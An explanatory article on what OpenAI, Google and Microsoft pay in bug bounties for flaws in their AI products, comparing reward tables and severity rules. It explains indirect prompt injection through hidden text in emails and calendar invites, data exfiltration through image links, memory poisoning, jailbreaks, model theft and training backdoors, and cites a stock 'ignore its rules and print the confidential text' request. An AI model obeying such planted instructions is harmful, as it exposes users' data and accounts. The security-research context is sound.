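# What AI developers pay for reported vulnerabilities in their products

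## How a bug bounty puts a price on a flaw

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer, under published rules, to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products. In 1983 the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, and Netscape started a program for its browser in 1995. Google has run one for its websites since 2010 and calls it a vulnerability reward program, or VRP. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company paid outside researchers more than $17 million in 2025, a record.

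AI developers adopted bug bounties later. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its program in April 2023. Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Anthropic (Claude), Apple and Amazon also pay for reports about their AI systems. Their published reward tables list dollar amounts for specific ways an AI product can fail. These amounts are not quite market prices, because the vendor alone sets them and rival buyers, such as brokers, spyware firms and intelligence agencies, sometimes pay more than $1 million for a flaw the vendor does not know about.

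People who report flaws range from students to full-time bounty hunters and security companies. OpenAI (2023) addressed its first invitation to "security researchers, ethical hackers, and technology enthusiasts". Most participants do it for the money, though reputation also matters. *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?*, a guide from HackerOne, the largest platform that runs bounties for other companies, lists leaderboards and reputation points among the attractions. A bounty also gives hunters permission to test a company's systems. Anyone who does so uninvited risks legal threats or prosecution, so a careful hunter first reads the scope, the part of the rules that sets out which systems outsiders may test and how.

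### From report to payment

Suppose an online shop displays a customer's order at a web address ending in 1001. The customer changes the number to 1002 and sees a stranger's order, including the stranger's home address, because the shop's code never checked whether the customer was allowed to see it. Security researchers call this a missing access check, or an insecure direct object reference. It is a conventional vulnerability, meaning a flaw in ordinary code or configuration that can be exploited without an AI model.

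The finder writes up the flaw and submits it through the company's own form or a platform such as Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses for both submissions and payments. A good report explains how to reproduce the flaw and includes a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the attack works. Vendors limit what the finder may access when building that demonstration. Google, for example, tells researchers to target only their own accounts and never try to reach anyone else's data.

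Triage analysts read the report next. In its training material on bounties, Salesforce describes their job as confirming that the report has enough information to establish severity and verifying the flaw's real impact. They reject reports that are out of scope or describe an attack that does not work, as well as duplicates, because most vendors, including Google, pay only the first person to report a flaw.

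This stage was never efficient. Older estimates for HackerOne put the invalid share of reports at 50 to 70 percent, and AI tools have since made a plausible-looking report nearly free to produce. Several companies changed their rules in 2026 because of it:

- GitHub, which hosts software code, split its bounty into a public and a private program in July, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, described.
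- Apple capped the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings filled its review queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.
- Google suspended its paid program for open-source software. It found the vast majority of automated submissions invalid, Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reported.

If the report passes the initial checks, the vendor rates the flaw's severity, meaning how much harm it allows. Engineers repair the flaw and a panel decides the reward. The repair often comes well before the payment. *Hacking OpenAI*, by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), gives one timeline. These are the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI. They submitted their report through Bugcrowd on the morning of July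 25, 2026, and added proof of its impact that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission and paid them $6,500 on September 1, more than five weeks later. Part of their work had involved a forum that another company hosted and that OpenAI's rules excluded from testing. OpenAI told them the award covered only the flaw on its own side.

### Flaws that need an AI model

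Google treats a flaw as an AI issue when interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A missing access check on the Gemini website would therefore be a conventional vulnerability.

Many AI vulnerabilities start with prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has to read as a single stream of text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. In a direct prompt injection, the user exploits this by typing their own instructions. For example, a user tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and print the confidential text its developer gave it, and the chatbot does. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read while working for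 someone else. An email might contain instructions in white text on a white background, which an assistant follows when the recipient asks it to summarize their inbox.

What the assistant does next determines which row of a reward table applies. Sending the victim's private data to the attacker is data exfiltration. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the example of a hidden prompt that summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. If the assistant changes something, Google calls this a rogue action. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's definition, which covers attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data" with a clear effect on security. OODA Loop's example is a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door.

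Google pays for a prompt injection when it harms a victim's data or account. It regards an injection that only changes what the model writes as a content problem and excludes it, even if the technique is the same. This explains why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as out of scope, although the program pays for one that unlocks a door.

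Model theft is the extraction of a model's complete confidential parameters, the numbers learned in training that make it work. An attacker might send a commercial model many carefully chosen queries and compute its exact parameters from the answers. Google's rules of March 2025 excluded attacks that recover a model only approximately.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to tell a user how to make a poison, but give the recipe when the user asks for it as a scene in a novel. The attacker hasn't reached anyone else's account or data, which is one reason jailbreaks fit badly into an ordinary bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks under separate arrangements.

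### Vulnerabilities and abuse risks

The online shop can fix its missing access check completely with a few lines of code. Many other problems have no such fix. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* describes a social network that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends already use the app. The feature works as intended, but if the app allows unlimited lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of users. The company could remove the feature, but that would annoy people who like it. Setting a quota is more sensible, though spammers could still collect some data, only less of it and more slowly.

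A company can fix a security vulnerability, but it can only reduce an abuse risk, because that risk is inherent in a feature.

As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards by combining the probability of an attack with its impact. Probability fell if the attacker had to guess a victim's ID or already have access to the victim's device, or if the victim was likely to notice. Impact rose with the number of users at risk and the potential for privacy violations or financial loss. Payments ran from $100 to $13,337, and a report that scored low on both counts earned only a public credit. Google also wanted evidence of scale or of harm to privacy. For example, a way to post masses of fake reviews on Google Maps undetected qualified, but a tip about one business with suspicious ratings did not.

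AI products blur the line between a vulnerability and an abuse risk. An email assistant is meant to read emails from strangers, and developers have no patch that makes a model ignore every hostile instruction in them. They can close a particular route, for example by having the assistant ask before it sends anything to a new address, but the model's underlying weakness remains. An indirect prompt injection therefore resembles a vulnerability in that developers can close the route it uses, and an abuse risk in that they can't fully fix the model.

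In 2023 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that fall short of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The new program's rules retain part of the earlier objection. Issues outside its listed categories may still earn a reward, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A prompt injection must work at least half the time, a condition that would make little sense for a missing access check because that flaw is present on every attempt.

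OpenAI's staff may also move a report between the safety and security programs, which can reduce the researcher's payment. Quinn reported that in spring 2026 the safety program paid at most $7,500 for flaws in OpenAI's agentic products (those that act on a user's behalf), while the security program's maximum was $100,000. Google instead put abuse and security issues in a single table for its AI program, and one panel awards the highest amount that either category allows.

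### How to read a reward table

Most reward tables are grids. The rows usually list flaws, with the most harmful at the top. The columns list severity ratings, as in Microsoft's table for Copilot, or product tiers, as in Google's. Product tiers are groups of products ranked by how much they matter to the vendor. Each cell gives the base reward as a fixed sum, a range or a maximum.

A vendor may then adjust the base reward for the quality of the report. Under Google's general rules of February 2025, a report that explained the root cause and proposed a patch earned 1.5 times the base reward, and a report below the "good" standard earned half. A vendor has practical reasons to pay for quality. OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker can exploit it, which helps them develop a fix (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000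 with bonuses*).

Google also reduced rewards, for instance when an attack needed prior access or a lot of cooperation from the victim. One of its worked examples was a missing access check in Google Chat that revealed only how many messages a person had sent in the past day. The minor impact reduced the reward from a base of $10,000 to $7,500. Google's panel could also add a $1,000 bonus at its discretion, and the company occasionally offered 75 percent extra on chosen targets for a limited time. OpenAI now has a five-tier loyalty scheme for researchers and separate bonus pools for newly launched features.

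Researchers still can't calculate a reward with certainty, because the panel makes the final decision. Google's rules are also inconsistent on the central question of impact. They say that the panel judges the impact researchers actually report, not a potential one, but also that it will consider the maximum impact and routinely pays more when a reporter failed to notice how serious a flaw was.

An invented vendor shows how the parts combine. It sells an office suite, a note-taking app and an experimental travel planner, all with the same AI assistant. In each of them, the assistant follows instructions hidden in a shared document and sends data to the attacker. The vendor's base rewards for data exfiltration are:

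| Severity | Office suite (flagship tier) | Note-taking app (standard tier) | Travel planner (experimental tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $12,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Low | $800 | $400 | Public credit only |

An excellent report earns 1.5 times the base, an ordinary one earns the base, and a poor one earns half.

A researcher finds the flaw in the office suite and shows that whole files leak as soon as the victim opens the document. The vendor rates it high. With a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix, the report earns $12,000 × 1.5 = $18,000. A vague report would have earned $12,000 × 0.5 = $6,000, the same as an ordinary report of the high-severity version in the note-taking app. If the office suite instead displays a warning that the victim has to dismiss, and only file names leak, the severity drops to medium and an ordinary report earns $4,000.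 A vague report of that milder version in the travel planner earns $400 × 0.5 = $200. The largest of these rewards is 90 times the smallest, although the assistant makes the same mistake in every case.

### Why the maximum says little about the usual payment

This vendor could truthfully advertise rewards of "up to $18,000" and go years without paying that much. Real maximum payouts work the same way. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product. Only "exceptional" critical findings can reach $100,000, and the advertised $172,000 requires bonuses on top of that.

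Actual payments are much lower. According to Quinn, as of spring 2026 the average payment from OpenAI's security program over three months was $590.95, about one 170th of the $100,000 maximum. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, found that most of the first rewards were between $200 and $300, when the maximum was $20,000. These figures don't show that OpenAI underpays for serious flaws, since they could reflect many minor findings and only a few serious ones. The spring figure also predates November 2026, when OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average.

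The gap is narrower for Google's Chrome browser. Google (2025) counted 337 valid Chrome reports in 2024 and paid $3.4 million, or roughly $10,000 per report. The highest single reward was $100,115, about ten times that average.

OpenAI paid the Hacktron researchers $6,500 for a report showing that outsiders could take over employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the company's internal code. That was eleven times its average payout in the spring, but 6.5 percent of the maximum then on offer. The forum's exclusion may explain some of the difference. The base reward for a given flaw in a given product is therefore a better guide for comparing vendors than the headline figure.

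## Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program

Google started paying for flaws in generative AI in October 2023, when it extended its Abuse VRP, the program for features that people can misuse. It published a list of attack scenarios and marked each one as in or out of scope. Google (2023) excluded, for example, anything harmful that people could already do with other tools. A report earned nothing if it showed a chatbot finding a vulnerability that a publicly available code scanner would also have found, or answering a dangerous question whose answer was already online. Researchers could still submit an unlisted flaw if it met the program's general conditions.

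In the program's first year, Google received more than 150 reports and paid just over $55,000 in rewards, an average of about $370 per report, including those that earned nothing. One report in six led to what Google called key improvements. A live hacking event for language-model products produced only 35 reports, but Google paid more than $87,000 for them.

Researchers found the arrangement confusing because an AI flaw could look like either an abuse risk or a security vulnerability, and Google had a separate reward table for each. TechRadar reported that two Google employees, Parsons and Bennett, admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". On October 6, 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The new program took over AI issues from the Abuse VRP. Its highest base reward was $20,000,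 about 50% more than the Abuse VRP's maximum of $13,337 in March 2025.

Google has changed several of its other bounties since it launched the AI program in October 2025. It cut Chrome's standard rewards and raised Android's highest ones in the spring of 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. In October 2026 it reversed part of the Chrome cut, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that month that Google had suspended its bounty for open-source software. None of these announcements concerned the AI program, and the amounts below are those from its launch.

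### Eight classes and three product tiers

The flagship tier contains Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, the less central Workspace applications and AI Studio, where developers build software with Gemini. Other AI features in Google's products make up the lowest tier, with some exceptions.

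Google divides flaws into eight classes, coded S1, S2 and A1 to A6. S and A presumably stand for security and abuse. SecurityWeek reported the amounts for the two S classes. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) gave the maximum for phishing enablement and model theft, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* added the maximum for context manipulation.

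| Class | What the attacker achieves | Base reward, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 flagship, $15,000 standard |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Obtains a victim's private data | $15,000 flagship, $15,000 standard, $10,000 other |
| Phishing enablement | Uses a Google AI product to deceive other users | Up to $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's complete confidential parameters | Up to $5,000 |
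| Context manipulation | Alters what a victim's assistant takes into account | Up to $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets past a restriction on access | Below $5,000 |
| Unauthorized product usage | Uses a feature without being entitled to it | Below $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Stops an AI product from working for someone else | Below $5,000; $100 standard |

Press accounts differ on the lowest amounts. SQ Magazine, a technology site, gave a rough range of $100 to $5,000 for access control bypass and unauthorized usage, while Particle.news reported less than $5,000 for both. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) gives $100 for denial of service as the lowest reward in the program.

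The same kind of attack can fall into different classes, depending on what it does. Suppose a stranger sends a Gemini user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, and Gemini reads them when the user asks about the day's appointments. If the instructions make Gemini delete the user's files, the attack is a rogue action with a base reward of $20,000, because Gemini is a flagship product. If they make Gemini send the user's private notes to the stranger, the attack is data exfiltration, with a base reward of $15,000.

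The instructions might instead plant a false fact in the assistant's long-term memory, distorting later conversations. This would be context manipulation, for which Google pays at most $5,000. If the instructions stopped the assistant from answering that user at all, the flaw would be a cross-user denial of service. Google would pay nothing if they changed only the wording of an answer, such as by making Gemini list the day's appointments in a different style.

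Many attacks exfiltrate data through images, so they can work even if the assistant can't send email. The hidden instructions tell the model to display a picture from the attacker's server and to write the private text into the picture's web address. The victim's browser then requests the picture, and the request delivers the text to the attacker. The user may see only a broken image. Participants in Google's 2023 event had already found a way to exfiltrate data from Bard (now Gemini) through prompt injection.

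Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or other secrets. An attacker might get a Google AI product to show other users a false sign-in form at a genuine Google web address. Because the address is genuine, those users would have little reason to distrust the form. Yet reporting such a flaw earns at most a third of what reporting data exfiltration earns in a flagship product, perhaps because the victim still has to type in the password.

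The reward for an access control bypass is low for how serious the name sounds. A bypass that exposed someone's private email would count as data exfiltration, so this class probably covers information that Google meant to restrict but that isn't sensitive. Unauthorized product usage would include turning on a paid Gemini feature in a free account. Google bears most of the loss in such cases, as it does with model theft.

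The product has a limited effect on rewards in the two highest classes. Data exfiltration earns the same in AI Studio as in Gmail, and even in the lowest tier it earns $10,000, twice the maximum for phishing enablement in a flagship product. One rogue action in a flagship product earns as much as 200 denial-of-service reports in the standard tier.

### Report quality and novelty

When the AI program launched, Google paid the base reward for a good report, 1.2 times that amount for an excellent one and 0.8 times for a poor one. It planned to lower the multiplier for poor reports to 0.5. Google said it had adopted the multipliers from its general program, so the general program's multipliers must have changed since February 2025.

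A data exfiltration flaw in AI Studio has a base reward of $15,000. An excellent report earns $18,000. A poor one earned $12,000 under the launch rules and would earn $7,500 with the lower factor. Report quality can therefore affect the reward more than the choice of target. At launch, a poor report of a rogue action in Gmail earned $16,000 ($20,000 × 0.8), less than the excellent report on AI Studio.

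An unusually original finding can also earn a novelty bonus of $1,000 to $5,000. For the most valuable report possible, the order of the calculation makes a difference:

- If Google multiplies first and then adds the bonus, the researcher gets $20,000 × 1.2 + $5,000 = $29,000.
- If Google adds the bonus first, the researcher gets ($20,000 + $5,000) × 1.2 = $30,000.

Google advertised rewards of "as much as $30,000" in the announcement that Miliani quoted. Only the second order produces that figure, so Google probably uses that one, unless the company rounded up. Some headlines about the launch gave $20,000, which is the highest base reward. Others gave $30,000, which requires a rogue action in a flagship product, an excellent report and the full novelty bonus.

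Researchers can donate their rewards to charity, and Google doubles the donation, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Google donates any reward unclaimed after 12 months to a charity of its choice.

### One panel for abuse and security

The program's single panel pays the higher of the abuse and security amounts. This also removes a risk for researchers, whose payment under separate programs depended partly on which team received their report.

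For example, suppose an attack on a flagship product displays a false sign-in form that also collects the victim's stored documents. The base reward would be up to $5,000 for phishing enablement and up to $15,000 for data exfiltration. The panel would base its payment on the $15,000 figure rather than adding the two together.

The researcher still has to show the more serious harm. Google requires reporters to verify their findings and demonstrate, in plain language, a clear threat within the program's scope. A researcher who showed the panel only the false form, and not the stolen documents, might have trouble claiming the higher amount.

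### Why Google pays nothing for jailbreaks

The AI program excludes jailbreaks, direct prompt injections and alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. According to McDade, it also excludes hate speech and copyright infringement in a model's output. Google said it "cares deeply" about such problems but didn't consider a bug bounty the right format for content issues. It asks people to report them through each product's feedback function.

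This approach is reasonable for most bad output. When a chatbot gets a date wrong or writes something offensive, no one has attacked it, and its developer may learn more from thousands of ordinary complaints than from one careful report. Paying for each example would also be expensive, because anyone can produce another by rephrasing the question.

The feedback function is less suited to reporting a jailbreak that works reliably on many dangerous questions. Other people can copy such a jailbreak, and finding one may take weeks of skilled work. Because the feedback function offers no payment, a researcher who wants to be paid has more reason to study OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

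The boundary of this exclusion is also difficult to draw, because the same words may work equally well as a direct or an indirect prompt injection. Google does not pay a researcher just for discovering the words in a private chat. To qualify, the researcher must hide them in something that another person's assistant will read and show that this harms that person's account.

### AI features in Chrome and Android

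Google also pays for some AI flaws outside the AI program. It says it added reward categories for AI features to the Chrome program during 2025. Indirect prompt injection is a particular danger for Chrome's AI agent because the agent can click, type and move between websites on a user's behalf, and any page it visits may contain hostile text.

In December 2025 Google offered up to $20,000 for reports that demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's AI agent. For example, a malicious shopping page might make the agent access the user's bank account. The maximum equals the base reward for a rogue action in a flagship product, so researchers lose little by reporting such a flaw to the Chrome team.

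In *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, Gangwar (2026) described another $20,000 maximum in October 2026, this one for high-impact browser bugs. It was part of a revision that, according to Kovacs, focused on complex memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how conventional code handles a computer's memory and are unrelated to the agent.

*Google*, an account of the company's 2025 payments by the German outlet heise online, describes logic errors in how Gemini ran on Android devices that let an attacker bypass the lock screen. Google treated these as findings in its Android program. A flaw of this kind could plausibly have belonged to either that program or the AI program, because the fault was in the code around the model but the attacker reached it through the assistant.

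### What Google has paid

Google began paying for flaws in AI products in 2023 and had paid more than $430,000 by October 2025. Press accounts agree that it paid about $890,000 in 2025 alone. That was 5 percent of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its bounty programs that year, and nearly twice the $482,000 it paid for abuse risks that didn't involve AI.

The accounts differ on how much of the $890,000 came from the new program. heise online put its share at $390,000, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* put it at $350,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributed the entire sum to the AI program. That seems unlikely if it means the separate program, which existed for less than three months of 2025, but SecurityWeek may have used the new name for all of Google's AI rewards.

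The totals conflict even without SecurityWeek's version. Subtracting $350,000 or $390,000 from $890,000 leaves $500,000 to $540,000 for AI flaws under the older arrangements in 2025. But Google's total for those arrangements was only "over $430,000" from 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes most of the same year.

Live hacking events do not seem to explain the gap, even though one in Tokyo in April 2025 paid more than $400,000 for AI flaws. If Google left this event out of the $430,000 but included it in the $890,000, the other AI rewards under the older arrangements in 2025 would come to between $100,000 and $140,000. Adding the $55,000 from the first year and the $87,000 from the earlier event would give at most $282,000, which is now well short of $430,000.

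Google may have recorded some rewards months after the reports arrived, or counted flaws in Chrome and Android differently in each total. Its short review of 2025 doesn't explain the discrepancy because it gives no annual figure for AI. The $890,000 figure is the safest to use for 2025, since all three outlets report it. The split between the old and new programs is uncertain by at least $40,000, so it isn't a reliable basis for estimating how much the new reward table changed Google's spending.

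## Microsoft's bounties for Copilot

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several assistants and has published reward tables for two of them. One is the consumer version, which people use with a personal account on the web, in the Edge browser, Windows, WhatsApp and Telegram, and on phones. The other, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and other office applications, where it can use an organization's emails and files.

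Only the consumer bounty is still open. Microsoft ran the one for Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and limited it to participants in Zero Day Quest, its annual hacking competition. A researcher who finds a flaw in that product today can probably still earn a reward, because Microsoft made all its online services eligible by default in December 2025, under the policy in its *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025). The amount is harder to predict, since Microsoft does not seem to have published a reward table for the product since the bounty closed. The policy also covers open-source and third-party components. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the wider scope led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in rewards, or roughly $2,700 per report.

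### The two tables

In early 2026 the tables had the same layout. Each listed 14 types of flaw, four severity ratings and three levels of report quality, and Microsoft advertised rewards of $250 to $30,000 in both. Most of the types are conventional. Four of these are useful for comparison with the AI types:

- Deserialization is the step in which a program turns stored or transmitted data back into working objects. If an attacker controls the data, the program may end up running the attacker's code.
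- Code injection also makes a program run an attacker's code, which the attacker slips into its input.
- Improper access control includes the online shop's missing access check.
- Information disclosure exposes data in some other conventional way, for example through a badly configured storage account.

The consumer rewards below are from Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* as of April 2026. Each cell lists the amounts for a low-, medium- and high-quality report, in that order.

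| Consumer Copilot | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserialization of untrusted data | $10,000 / $20,000 / $30,000 | $10,000 / $15,000 / $20,000 | $1,000 / $3,000 / $5,000 |
| Code injection | $10,000 / $20,000 / $30,000 | $10,000 / $15,000 / $20,000 | $1,000 / $3,000 / $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $6,000 / $10,000 / $20,000 | $2,000 / $4,000 / $10,000 | $500 / $1,000 / $3,000 |
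| Information disclosure | $4,000 / $8,000 / $12,000 | $2,000 / $4,000 / $6,000 | $500 / $1,000 / $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation (AI) | $2,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 | $1,250 / $2,500 / $4,000 | $250 / $500 / $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure (AI) | $2,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 | $1,250 / $2,500 / $4,000 | $250 / $500 / $1,000 |

These are the same rows for Microsoft 365 Copilot during the event:

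| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserialization of untrusted data | $10,000 / $20,000 / $30,000 | $10,000 / $15,000 / $20,000 | $0 |
| Code injection | $10,000 / $20,000 / $30,000 | $10,000 / $15,000 / $20,000 | $0 |
| Improper access control | $10,000 / $15,000 / $20,000 | $4,000 / $6,000 / $10,000 | $0 |
| Information disclosure | $2,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 | $1,250 / $2,500 / $4,000 | $0 |
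| Inference manipulation (AI) | $2,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 | $1,250 / $2,500 / $4,000 | $0 |
| Inferential information disclosure (AI) | $2,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 | $1,250 / $2,500 / $4,000 | $0 |

Microsoft paid nothing for low-severity flaws in either product. The $250 minimum for Microsoft 365 Copilot did not match its reward table, where the smallest reward was $1,250.

Microsoft paid much less for the two AI types than for code injection. A critical AI flaw earned at most $8,000, compared with up to $30,000 for critical code injection. Even a poor report of critical code injection earned more than an excellent report of a critical AI flaw. Microsoft put both AI types in its lowest price band, together with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser.

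### Complete and incomplete reports

Microsoft abandoned the three quality levels on October 20, 2026. Microsoft (2026) now rates each report as Complete or Not Complete. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had already used this system in its .NET bounty. An eligible Complete report may earn more than one rated Not Complete, but the rating does not affect the flaw's severity. Microsoft's examples of how rewards changed use figures from its Azure bounty, not Copilot's.

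Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles the reports) contains the old definitions of report quality. A low-quality report had enough information to reproduce the flaw but no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report added a reliable, minimal proof of concept, and a high-quality report also correctly explained how the flaw worked. A Complete report needs all of this, including the root cause as far as the researcher can determine it, and must also describe the conditions for the attack and what an attacker could achieve.

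This change could hurt researchers who can demonstrate a flaw but not explain it. In April 2026, a report that reliably demonstrated critical code injection but lacked a technical analysis was rated medium quality and worth $20,000. Now Microsoft would presumably rate it Not Complete, the same as a report with no reliable proof of concept.

Researchers also have little chance to improve a weak report. Microsoft may ask for more information, but it bases the rating on the original submission. AI flaws could be harder to document to this standard, because a model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and not on the next. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID of the chat in which the attack worked, which a researcher can get by typing "/id" into Copilot.

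### What counts as an AI flaw

Microsoft (2023) introduced three AI categories in August 2023. Two of them were still in its reward table in April 2026.

Inference manipulation means changing a model's response to an individual request without changing the model. The category includes most prompt injections. In Microsoft's example, the model follows text from an untrusted source that contradicts the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The category also includes input perturbation, in which an attacker makes small changes to valid input to cause an error. Microsoft's example is an image altered so that a model misclassifies it.

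Inferential information disclosure means using a model's answers to work out confidential information in its training data, its parameters or other people's prompts. For example, if someone's medical record was in the training data, an attacker who knows part of it might use the model's answers to infer the rest. Microsoft calls this attribute inference. If an attacker gets the information another way, such as from an unprotected storage account, Microsoft treats the flaw as ordinary information disclosure, which has a higher reward in consumer Copilot.

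The third category, model manipulation, covered attacks on training. In Microsoft's example, an attacker plants a backdoor during training that particular inputs trigger in the finished model. Microsoft once paid as much for this category as for the other two, but removed it from the consumer table on September 16, 2025. The only reason Microsoft gave in its revision history was to match the table to its severity classification, which no longer includes the category. Outsiders would in any case have had trouble demonstrating such an attack without tampering with a real product's training.

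Microsoft's exclusions are similar to Google's. It pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the person who typed it, or for a chatbot that only appears to run code. It doesn't regard extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability. If the flaw is in one of OpenAI's models, on which Copilot has long relied, Microsoft sends researchers to OpenAI. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it excluded flaws in agents that customers had built badly.

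### How Microsoft sets the severity

Microsoft decides which column of the table applies using two severity classifications, one for AI systems and one for online services in general. It treats both as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

For conventional flaws, severity depends mainly on the data at risk. Microsoft sorts data into four classes:

| Data class | Microsoft's examples | Usual severity |
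|---|---|---|
| Highly confidential | Payment data, customer data, software tokens | Critical |
| Confidential | Confidential source code, business account data | Important |
| General | A postal code not tied to a person | Moderate |
| Public | Open-source code, published financial reports | Low |

Microsoft rates a missing access check as critical if it exposes another customer's sensitive data, and as important if it lets an ordinary user see data meant for privileged users.

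Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection partly by how much the victim has to do. An injection that sends another user's data to the attacker, or takes privileged actions in that user's name, is rated critical if it needs no action from the victim (a "zero-click" attack). If the victim must click at least once, the rating drops to important. Microsoft treats an injection that only influences the model's output as a content issue, so it gets no severity rating and earns no bounty.

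Microsoft lists rewards of up to $1,000 for prompt injections rated moderate in consumer Copilot, but these definitions leave no obvious way to earn them. The classification goes straight from important to content issues, with no moderate level in between. A panel could still lower the rating of an attack that was especially difficult to carry out.

Inferential information disclosure follows the data classes again, though with lower ratings:

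| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | The model's architecture or parameters | Critical |
| Training data reconstruction | Individual records from the training data | Important |
| Attribute inference | Sensitive details missing from a known record | Important |
| Input extraction | What other users typed | Important |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate |
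| Property inference | General facts about the training data | Moderate |

Model theft is the only attack in this category that can be rated critical, and so the only one that could earn $8,000. Google pays at most $5,000 for it. Microsoft's definition also seems easier to meet, because its example is a copy that works like the original, while Google's March 2025 rules excluded approximate copies. But Copilot depends on OpenAI, so the difference could be irrelevant if the copied model turned out to be OpenAI's.

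The two classifications can give very different prices for the same harm. Suppose an attacker obtains a private conversation that another customer had with consumer Copilot, and the researcher who reports the flaw writes an excellent report. Customer data is highly confidential, so the published documents suggest these rewards:

- $20,000 if the website failed to check who was asking for the conversation. This is critical improper access control.
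- $8,000 if a hidden instruction made the victim's Copilot send the conversation to the attacker without a click. This is critical inference manipulation.
- $4,000 if the attacker typed something that made the model repeat the conversation. This is input extraction, which cannot be more than important.

The bounty for the first flaw is five times the bounty for the last, even though each exposes the same conversation. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a missing access check might expose every customer's conversations, while a model might reveal only fragments of a few. However, the classification doesn't mention the number of victims.

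### One deserialization flaw in both products

The bounty for a deserialization flaw depends heavily on its severity and the quality of the report. Copilot would have such a flaw if its servers accepted a file from a user and rebuilt the objects described in it without checking them first.

In the worst case, an attacker without an account can use the file to run code on servers that handle other organizations' data. Microsoft's example of a critical deserialization flaw is almost identical. In early 2026, Microsoft would have paid the finder of this flaw in either product $30,000 for a high-quality report, $20,000 for medium quality and $10,000 for low quality.

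If the attacker could compromise only a system that processes the attacker's own data, the flaw would probably be rated important. A high-quality report would have earned $20,000. A report without a reliable proof of concept would have counted as low-quality and earned $10,000, the same as for the critical version of the flaw.

The products began to differ at moderate severity, where consumer Copilot paid $5,000, $3,000 or $1,000 and Microsoft 365 Copilot paid nothing. The $5,000 may be difficult to collect because Microsoft's example of a moderate deserialization flaw is one that stops a server from working, and the consumer rules exclude denial-of-service attacks. The finder would need a moderate flaw with some other effect.

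Microsoft gives no reason for paying nothing for moderate flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, from February 2025, explained that it started paying for them in the consumer products because they "can have significant implications" for those products' security and reliability. That argument applies at least as well to an assistant that reads company email. The reason for the exclusion is probably the Zero Day Quest competition, which Microsoft designed to find high-impact flaws. Small rewards for moderate ones would have drawn participants and reviewers away from that work during its single month.

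### Prompt injections in practice

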